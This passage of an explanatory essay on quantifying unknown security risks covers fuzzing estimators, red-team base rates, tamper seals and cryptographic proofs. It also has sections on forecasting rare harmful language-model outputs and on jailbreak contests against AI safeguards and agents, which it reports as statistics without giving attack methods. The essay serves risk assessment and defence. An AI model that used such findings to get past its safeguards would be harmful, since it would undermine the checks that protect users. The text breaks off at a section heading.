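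Coverage is hard to predict partly because AFL keeps the inputs that reached new code and modifies them to make more, so one new input can lead to many others that reach a whole region of the program. Ten minutes into the same campaign, the inputs had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of hitting a given error rises as the campaign goes on. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Human attackers also learn from partial success, so estimates based on their record presumably have the same bias.

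With a fuzzer that doesn't learn, the error tends to go the other way. One input usually passes through many pieces of code, so an analyst who counts each piece as a species counts the same event many times. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example where the first input touches 23 pieces, so the estimated "probability" of finding something new is 23. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one singleton, a piece of code no other input has reached. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

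These biases have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. One proposed way to correct the bias from learning is to wait to estimate the total until species seen exactly once no longer outnumber those seen exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this method in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, partly on artificial programs where they know the right answer.

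Böhme points out that the guarantee covers only inputs the fuzzer could have generated and flaws it could have recognised, and better estimators won't remove that limit. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate leaves out that failure. A fuzzer could easily have generated the right messages for Kocher's attack, but it would not have recognised the flaw unless somebody had thought to check the running time, because every message would otherwise have looked normal. Böhme therefore describes the result as the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer, and similar or smaller resources, finds something the assessor missed.

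### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture estimates the number of remaining flaws by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a system, another finds 20, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 20, or 30%. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's 30 flaws are about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. The general formula is

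total ≈ n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the overlap. The two teams have found 44 different flaws between them, which leaves about 56. Ecologists count the fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The formula can give far too low a number when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the system has 20 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The first team finds 12 of the easy flaws and 18 of the hard ones, and the second finds 10 of each. By chance alone, the teams should share about 6 easy flaws and probably no hard ones. They then report 30 flaws and 20 flaws, with 6 in common, as before, so the formula still gives 100, although the true number is 1,020. The shared flaws are mostly easy ones, so the overlap makes the teams look more thorough than they are. Flaws that neither team could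 have found don't affect the figures.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide up the work, so that one tests the network and the other the login page, their findings will overlap little even if the system has few flaws. More often, though, the two teams have the same training and tools, and then the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Spring thinks the method doesn't work for fuzzing at all, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the two searches aren't statistically independent. The first problem alone can double the estimate to 200, if an analyst decides that only 3 of the 6 shared flaws are really the same.

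### Do the flaws run out?

Counting the remaining vulnerabilities makes sense only if there are few enough to exhaust. Spring quotes two security writers who disagree about this. Dan Geer thinks vulnerabilities are scarce enough that a buyer could corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the many easy ones makes software much safer.

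The best-known data come from *Milk or Wine* (2006), in which Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether software improves with age. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, through fifteen versions and 7.5 years. About 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, as they should if fewer were left to find, but the decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

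A falling rate of reports is some evidence for Geer's view, but the rate would also fall if people lost interest in searching old code. It mostly reflects the methods of the time. If someone invents a new kind of attack, code that seemed to have few flaws left may turn out to contain many. Newer code introduced 38% of the reported vulnerabilities, so developers who remove the old flaws still have to keep up with the ones they add.

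Spring argues from the theory of computation that the supply of vulnerabilities never runs out. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Spring imagines a function that labels each state of any program as secure or insecure. Such a function would require knowing how many states each program goes through, and therefore whether it ever stops. Turing's proof rules that out, so no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in every program.

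To apply this to real systems, Spring has to answer the objection that computers have finite memories, so someone could in principle check every state. One reply is that a program with a network connection can go on reading and writing without limit, so the infinite model fits better. The other is that checking every state is infeasible even for an isolated program, because with 3.5 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than 8 billion digits.

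Both replies support the claim that nobody can check everything, but Spring's conclusion that there are always more vulnerabilities doesn't follow from it. The theorems are about methods that must work for every program, and they don't imply that any particular program has infinitely many flaws, or even one. A proof can cover a huge number of states at once, just as we can know that the sum of any two even numbers is even without testing every pair. Spring accepts that proofs can do this for specific properties, but objects that verifying a whole system would still leave too many combinations to search. Having too many combinations to search is not evidence that any of them contains a flaw.

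The argument has two smaller gaps. First, Spring treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". The programs that eventually stop are countable, and an algorithm can even list them, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs on the list. Second, infinitely many insecure states don't require infinitely many flaws, because one programming mistake can create an unlimited number of insecure states that a single patch removes.

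Spring may well be right about large commercial products, for the more ordinary reason that developers keep changing them. On any of these views, the chance that a browser or an operating system has a usable unlisted channel should be near 1. Computability theory gives no reason to put the chance that high for a few thousand lines of code that do one job and never change.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

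Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it. A common target for the most critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) how far out of reach this is. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and the assessors start out treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

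∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where both integrals run over all values of λ from zero up. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run perfectly for a year has an even chance of getting through the next year, and to have an even chance of a billion hours without failure it would first need a billion hours of perfect testing, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

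Bridge engineers can test a few critical points and infer the rest, because small changes in load produce small changes in stress. Software lacks this continuity. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who concluded that there is "little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones". Böhme thinks modern statistics has weakened this objection, because Good–Turing doesn't assume continuity. That is true for inputs drawn from a fixed source, but Good–Turing is also subject to the limit on very low rates, since even one singleton in n tests gives an estimate of 1/n.

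Assessors usually know something before testing starts, such as how carefully the developers worked. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed, lets them use this knowledge without inventing a complete prior. They state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the system has no flaw that could make it fail. They then use the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction while remaining consistent with those beliefs.

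Applied to attacks, let θ be the assessors' probability that no attack can succeed. In the worst case, the remaining probability all sits on a single success rate q. After n failed attempts, the chance that the next m also fail is then

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

and the assessors take the value of q that makes this smallest. If q is large, the tests would probably have revealed it. If q is tiny, it hardly matters over the next m attempts. After 300 failed attempts, with another 300 to come, the most damaging value is about 0.24%, which would get through the original test undetected almost half the time. This table compares the results with those from treating every success rate as equally likely:

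| Further attempts | Chance all fail, every rate equally likely | Chance all fail, θ = 90% and worst case otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 50% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 9% | 93% |
| 300,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

The results in the right-hand column are much better, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the 90% that the assessors supplied. As the number of future attempts grows, the result falls back to 90% and the 300 tests add almost nothing. The method works best when future use is not much greater than past testing. For a system that will face attackers for years, the assessors have to defend the 90% itself, which amounts to defending their completeness claim.

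### Forecasting rare failures in language models

The gap between testing and use is especially wide for AI language models. A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before the public sends it billions. If one prompt in a hundred million leads to a serious failure, a million test prompts will probably produce no such failures, while ten billion real ones will produce about a hundred.

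Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close the model comes to failing, even when it passes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

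They found a regular pattern in the highest probabilities. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000, and about 32% for the worst of a million. In practice, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it.

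Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That's a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation. But the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and the later sets were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this.

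Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure the probabilities themselves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 undisguised harmful requests, repeating each request 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 tries. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

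Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. An answer that this version gives a hundred times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the rule of three can only put the probability below 0.6% after 500 samples with no harmful answers. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

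Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, then an extremely long answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but testers only have to estimate probabilities of one in ten. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produce runaway output. The probabilities apply to an artificial collection of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

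Eshra and colleagues also explain why red teaming can't supply such figures directly. Automated red teaming is designed to shift towards prompts that work, so it finds severe failures without showing how common they are. Random sampling gives unbiased rates but rarely finds severe failures. Training a model to generate the rare cases doesn't fully solve the problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared such methods and found that none of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that collects real examples of the failure by sampling and then trains on them.

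Developers can reduce the mismatch between test prompts and real ones by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes identifying details from conversations with earlier models and has the new model write the next reply. Developers can then publish the misbehaviour rates they expect and compare them with the rates observed after release, which makes the forecast easy to falsify. But past users didn't know the new model's weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards can make catastrophic failures much more common.

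Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave Jones and colleagues' method a harder test, using prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

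They attribute part of the error to the curve, which may not be straight, and part to kinds of prompt missing from the test set. To study the missing kinds, they ran an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line that fitted the ordinary prompts did not indicate how well the optimised ones would work.

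Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it until its failures on the larger sets fell close to the line drawn from the smaller ones, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords it hadn't seen in training. But the training sets included the optimised attacks, and the researchers tested the trained model only on kinds of prompt it had seen in training. A developer can use this method against attacks that are too rare to show up in a small test, but only after somebody has thought of them.

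## How often do testers and red teams find what the defenders missed?

Forecasts like these need many attempted attacks on the system being assessed, and assessors of a new system may have very few. They can still look at how similar systems fared in authorised attacks. The share that were compromised is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If nine out of ten similar systems were compromised, a defender who claims a 1% chance for their own should be able to explain what makes it different.

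To estimate the risk from attacks the defenders didn't think of, assessors need both the base rate of break-ins and the share of break-ins that used a channel missing from the defenders' list. Few studies record that share.

### Weapon systems

The US Defense Department has its own testers attack weapon systems before it relies on them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, covers tests from 2012 to 2017. Most test teams had a few days to a few weeks, and one had only 41 hours. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO concluded that most weapon systems under development had major vulnerabilities. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers and failed only against people with physical access.

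Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this objection because real attackers don't face the testers' limits on time and money.

The attacks took very little imagination. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet. One team took control of a system through flaws that an earlier assessment had reported; the programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities listed there. Another team exploited ten flaws from earlier reports. These defenders knew about the flaws and hadn't fixed them, so the tests give good evidence of how well the programmes fixed known problems but almost no evidence about unimagined attacks.

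The tests had little chance of finding many new kinds of attack anyway. They generally left out industrial control systems and devices without an internet connection, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. In at least one case, the testers couldn't test the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it.

More recently, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found that 6 of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability in fiscal year 2025 were survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). These verdicts cover physical and electronic attack as well as hacking, but DOT&E attributes the 2025 shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. The rise from 30% to 50% may be chance, because with only 12 systems, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 79%.

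DOT&E also observed that its red teams were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. That could mean the defences have improved, but DOT&E says in the same passage that the red teams need more resources. Several years earlier, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) had warned of a widening gap between the capabilities of its red teams and those of hostile states. If that gap persists, a network can become harder for red teams to enter without becoming harder for hostile states to enter.

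### Tamper-indicating seals

Seals on cargo containers, electricity meters and nuclear material are meant to show that someone has been inside, not to keep people out. Defeating a seal means opening and resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to defeat tamper-indicating seals. Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 designs they studied, using tools that one person could easily carry. A decade later, Johnston (2006) reported in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* that the total had reached 244 out of 244. For the fastest attack on each seal, the median time was 43 seconds and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat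 it.

Johnston's team defeated all 244 seals, so the rule of three, applied to failures, implies with 95% confidence that the team could defeat at least 98.8% of similar seals. But the evidence for these defeats varied widely in quality. The team proved only 7% of its 393 attacks in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 30%, the users accepted after a briefing that the attack would work. For another 34%, there was no user or application to test against, and the team relied on its own experience.

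A perfect record can also result from the way testers decide when to stop. Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a vulnerability assessment has no clear end point, because nobody knows when the best attack has been found. They believe every security device has several vulnerabilities, and that an assessment that finds none has "zero value". Testers who think this way and have enough time will keep going until they succeed, so their success rate will approach 100% for almost any product. The time they needed is more informative than the success rate. For the fastest attack on each seal, the median time to come up with the idea was 12 minutes, so persistence can't explain much of this record.

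Johnston took the short times as a sign that the attacks were fairly obvious, which suggests that most were new instances of familiar tricks. But the seals also shared a deeper flaw, which is that a conventional seal has to store the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, giving the intruder time to hide or erase it. Johnston's alternative is to store a piece of information when the seal goes on and have the seal destroy it on any tampering. The intruder then has no evidence to erase and would have to recreate the destroyed information. Attacks that exploit the shared flaw could count as one new kind of attack or as 244 new instances, depending on how the analyst sorts them, as with the break-ins in the urn rules.

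### Several people searching for the same flaws

Neither the weapon tests nor the seal tests show what the testers missed. An experiment published in 2013 could measure this because it used a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The researchers hired 30 developers to review its code by hand. All seven flaws belonged to three well-known types, including SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches the database as a command. None of the 30 found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the difference between reviewers may partly reflect how willing they were to report a suspected flaw.

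Adding reviewers helps a great deal when each has a reasonable chance of spotting the flaw. If each has an independent one-in-three chance, ten reviewers will all miss it less than 2% of the time. But if none of them has heard of that kind of attack, each reviewer's chance is close to zero, and ten reviewers are little better than one.

Another experiment shows that having an attack in mind helps reviewers find flaws. Developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, and they detected the flaw more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Many of those who missed it at first found it after the researchers warned them it was there, a warning no one could give about an attack nobody has thought of. Even after the warning, 60 participants couldn't find the flaw.

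Two studies from 2017 measured how often separate parties find the same zero-day outside the laboratory. In one, the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart used a rare private collection of more than 200 zero-days. They estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw in the collection. CyberScoop reported that this contradicted much of the conventional wisdom about hoarding flaws. If that rate stayed constant, a secret flaw would have an even chance of lasting about 12 years before someone else disclosed it.

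Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris gave a higher estimate in *Taking Stock*, where 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly from browsers and Android, had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Researchers from both projects, including Herr and Ablon, appeared together on a conference panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the RAND study compared one private stockpile with what became public, while Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular products where many people search with similar tools and report what they find. Both probably undercount, since neither can detect another discoverer who keeps quiet, such as the pay-TV attacker who used timing before Kocher.

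Rediscovery rates also help estimate how many flaws remain. If all flaws were equally easy to find, a 5.7% rate would mean that public researchers disclose about one in 18 existing flaws each year. As with capture–recapture, though, the overlap is mostly among easy flaws, so the true share is likely lower. A defender who fixes everything the testers report may therefore remove only a small part of the flaws an attacker already knows about.

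### Safeguards on AI models

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. An input that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is a single approach that works for nearly all the requests the safeguards should block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme that the AI company Anthropic ran on a prototype of its filters. The 183 participants knew which ten questions the model was supposed to refuse, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get answers. None of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight levels to pass. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

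The public trial produces completely different success rates depending on what the analyst counts:

| Unit of comparison | People who passed every level | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems tested | at least one, on 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Participants | 4 of 339 | 1.2% |
| Hours of effort | 4 in about 3,700 | about one per 925 hours |
| Chats | 4 in more than 300,000 | fewer than one per 75,000 |

These rates are useful for assessing different risks. If one success is enough to cause the harm, or if the successful attacker will publish the method, assessors should care whether anyone gets through at all. If each success does a small, separate amount of harm, the rate per chat matters more, together with the number of chats.

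*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition, with 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents (models that can take actions, such as sending email) break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 97% chance in 100. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so the 60,000 successes represent far fewer separate ideas.

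The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. That success rate doesn't show how much harder some safeguards have become to break. For two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

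### Effort as a measure of security

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends, which could include money and skill as well as time. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails, but time alone means little for security because a system that nobody attacks can stay unbroken for years. The security counterpart of mean time to failure is therefore the mean effort to the next breach.

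If the chance of a breach is the same in every hour of attack, at a rate of λ per hour, then

P(no breach after h hours) = e^(−λh)

If attackers break into a system on average once per 100 hours of trying, about two-thirds of 41-hour tests, like the one GAO mentions, would end without a break-in. An adversary who spent 1,000 hours would almost certainly succeed. Discussing the password that was broken in nine seconds, a test official told GAO that it makes no real difference whether a password takes hours or days to break if the adversary has months or years to spend.

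For *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson tested whether the rate of breaches is constant by having students attack a university computer system and record the time they spent. They divided the attacks into three phases. In the first, attackers learn about the system, and few succeed. In the second, they try known methods, and breaches come much more often. In the third, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, and Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to become rare again. The times between breaches in the second phase fitted the constant-rate formula well.

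Mean effort measured in the middle phase therefore applies to known methods. Testers find unlisted attacks mainly in the last phase, which a short engagement may never reach. Anthropic's 3,000 hours were spread across 183 participants, or about 16 hours each. Much of that time must have gone on learning the system and trying familiar methods, so the total isn't equivalent to one team working on the problem for 3,000 hours.

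With that caveat, the bounty figures support a forecast. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours. The public trial should therefore have produced at most about four in 3,700 hours, and it produced one. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic changed the filters between the bounty and the trial so that they refused fewer harmless questions.

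Effort also falls steeply after the first success. At the median, Johnston's team needed 12 minutes to devise the fastest attack on a seal, 43 seconds to carry it out, and 9 cents' worth of extra materials to repeat it on another seal of the same design. People can copy a software attack for free, so the effort needed for the first breach is a poor guide to the effort needed for later ones.

### How the record misleads

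To get a base rate for a new system, assessors have to decide which past cases resemble it. A new weapon's control software could be grouped with weapon systems, 70% of which fell short of full survivability over nine years, or with all software that faces skilled attackers, where the figure is probably higher. A narrower class resembles the new system more closely but contains fewer cases, which makes the estimate less certain. With only the 12 systems from 2025, the interval is almost 60 percentage points wide.

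The cases are not a random sample either. DOT&E oversees mainly large or politically important programmes. GAO found programmes that hadn't yet had a security test, sometimes because officials feared it would interfere with operations. It warned against assuming those systems were either safer or less safe. Companies may be more willing to invite public attacks on safeguards they already trust, which would lower the published success rate.

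Missing reports can bias the rate in either direction. Red teams that value only successful attacks have little reason to write up the systems they couldn't break, so the record makes security look worse than it is. Manufacturers have the opposite incentive. Johnston and Garcia often saw makers or sellers test their own security products, and those tests typically found few vulnerabilities. They also describe being asked to assess a seal from a single sample that they had to return undamaged, though a real adversary could get dozens from the manufacturer for free.

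Even a perfectly representative success rate would not show what share of attacks the defenders had failed to imagine, because testers usually take the easiest route. GAO's test teams looked for the quickest or most effective way in and did not try to find every flaw. When a route the defenders had already listed is open, testers therefore tend to use it and miss any unlisted ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of systems have a listed flaw nobody has fixed, and that 50% have an unlisted channel, independently of the first. Testers try the listed flaws first and look for an unlisted channel only if those fail. Assume they always find one if it exists. Out of 100 systems, they succeed against 90 through listed flaws and 5 through unlisted channels, and fail against the other 5. Their success rate is 95%, but only 1 in 19 successes uses an unlisted channel, even though half the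 systems have one. The success rate would be the same if 95% of systems had an unfixed listed flaw and none had an unlisted channel.

If the defenders of the first group then fixed every listed flaw, the success rate would drop from 95% to 50%, and every remaining success would use a flaw they had not listed. Tests of well-maintained systems are therefore much better evidence about unlisted risk than tests of neglected ones, even though they produce fewer break-ins. Such tests are useful for this only if the defenders write down their threat model before the test starts. Afterwards, almost any successful attack can look like something they should have listed, as Schneier's reaction to the timing attack suggests.

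## How does cryptography bound attacks it cannot list?

Cryptographers write a threat model in advance that states what the attacker can see and ask for, how much computing power they can use, and what would count as success. The model doesn't list attacks. A scheme is secure if no algorithm within those limits succeeds with more than a tiny probability. This includes algorithms nobody has thought of, because the definition doesn't restrict how an algorithm works.

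Cryptographers use proofs because testing can't establish a claim about every possible algorithm. With a proof, they don't have to anticipate each attack and can consider a single question instead, usually whether a particular mathematical problem is hard.

### Security as a game

The standard definition of secrecy for public-key encryption takes the form of a game. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The referee flips a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result, and the attacker has to say which message it was. Pure guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure success by the advantage:

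advantage = 2 × P(attacker wins) − 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an attack on the encryption scheme Giophantus with an advantage of about 90%, meaning it identified the right message about 95% of the time. Giophantus failed by this definition, although the attackers hadn't recovered a key.

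The game is strict so that it covers many different attacks. If some method reveals only the first letter of a message, the attacker can win by choosing two messages with different first letters. The definition doesn't have to mention first letters or anything else that might leak.

The budget usually combines an attack's running time with its probability of success. A scheme has 128-bit security if, for every attack, the number of operations divided by the probability of success is at least 2¹²⁸. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations and works one time in 2²⁸ has a ratio of exactly 2¹²⁸, the minimum allowed.

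### Turning an attack into a solution

A reduction is a method for using any successful attack on a scheme to solve a mathematical problem. If the problem is hard, no such attack can exist. For RSA, the problem is to find a random number m, given the public numbers n and e and the value c = mᵉ mod n.

Suppose a simplified system sends random session keys encrypted in this way. An attacker collects 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts, about a trillion, all under the same public key, and wants to decrypt only one of them. The attack takes T operations and succeeds with probability ε.

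Somebody who wants to solve the RSA problem for a given c can use this attack without knowing how it works. They encrypt 2⁴⁰ − 1 random session keys of their own, hide c at a random place among them, and run the attack on the whole batch. Nothing distinguishes c from the rest, so if the attack decrypts one ciphertext, there is a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance that it is c. The attack therefore solves the RSA problem with probability ε/2⁴⁰, in T operations plus the comparatively small effort of preparing the batch. If the RSA problem has 128-bit hardness, then

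T / (ε/2⁴⁰) ≥ 2¹²⁸, so T/ε ≥ 2⁸⁸

The proof rules out every attack that takes fewer than 2⁸⁸ operations, including those nobody has imagined. But it starts from 128 bits of hardness and guarantees only 88 bits of security, a loss of 40 bits.

In this case a better reduction recovers all 40. For each place in the batch, the solver picks a fresh random number r and submits c × rᵉ mod n. Since c is mᵉ, this is the encryption of m × r, and it looks like any other ciphertext. Whichever one the attack decrypts, the solver divides the answer by that ciphertext's r and gets m. Any successful decryption therefore solves the problem, and T/ε ≥ 2¹²⁸. The system was this secure all along, but the first proof was too weak to show it. Blinding, the defence against timing attacks, uses the same multiplication.

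Sometimes, though, the gap in the proof corresponds to a real weakness. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes an attack on FrodoKEM, a scheme with a reputation for caution. If people send 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts to one public key of its smallest version, an attacker can decrypt one of them with a large-scale attack that is feasible today. The designers have since revised the scheme. Kyber, the key-exchange scheme that NIST has standardised as ML-KEM, also has a proof that loses security, and its documentation gives no figure for the loss.

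### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no hardness assumption. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender compares each message bit with the matching key bit and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

With a one-time pad, exactly one key turns any given n-bit message into any given n-bit ciphertext, and the sender had a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of using that key. The ciphertext is therefore equally likely whatever the message was, so by Bayes's theorem, seeing it doesn't change the probabilities the attacker assigns to each possible message. Claude Shannon published this proof in 1949. It holds against unlimited computing power and any method of analysing the ciphertext, including methods nobody has invented yet.

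A one-time pad needs a key as long as all the messages together, which the users must share in advance and never reuse. If they use a key twice, combining the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages. In the 1940s a Soviet supplier printed some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers read some of the Soviet messages.

The theorem also covers only secrecy. Changing one bit of the ciphertext changes the same bit of the message, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can alter it without reading it. The proof is correct, but it doesn't protect a bank against this kind of fraud.

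### Where the uncertainty returns

A security proof fails to protect users if the mathematical problem is easier than people thought, if real attackers can do something the definition left out, or if the software doesn't match the scheme in the proof. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of these three events, so bounding it takes three estimates rather than a list of attacks. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, all three events are ways for the argument to be unsound, and the proof doesn't give their probabilities.

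A hardness assumption can become less credible while the theorems that rest on it remain true. In 2012 three researchers published what they called "very strong hardness guarantees" for the ring-LWE problem. Their proof assumed that certain problems about ideal lattices, which are highly regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Later work gave a fast quantum attack on a well-known encryption system built on ideal lattices. According to the cr.yp.to blog, no expert would now rely on ideal lattices as the basis for security. Ring-LWE may still be hard, but the guarantee no longer provides much reason to think so.

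A theorem may also apply only to a much larger system than the one people use. Kyber's supporters cite a proof that its underlying problem is as hard on average as a related problem is in the worst case. The blog notes that nobody has such a proof for fewer than 10,000 dimensions, and that ML-KEM uses at most 1,024.

The definition matters just as much. A stricter version of the game lets the attacker ask for decryptions of other ciphertexts, as someone might by sending messages to a server and watching how it responds. The designers of HILA5, an encryption scheme, claimed it could withstand this, but it failed after fewer than 6,000 requests. Researchers found a fast attack of the same type on LEDAkem, but Bernstein doesn't count it as a break because LEDAkem's designers never promised to resist it. A user who didn't notice the missing promise would be as exposed with LEDAkem as with HILA5.

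HAWK's designers claimed that their signature scheme offered several guarantees beyond preventing outsiders from forging signatures. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim using games in which the attacker may register a public key they chose themselves. HAWK's reference software barely checked whether such a key was valid.

The software can also leak information that the definition assumes is hidden. Kyber's reference code has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, and most libraries that implement Kyber have patched the same kind of flaw.

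### A count of 69 submissions

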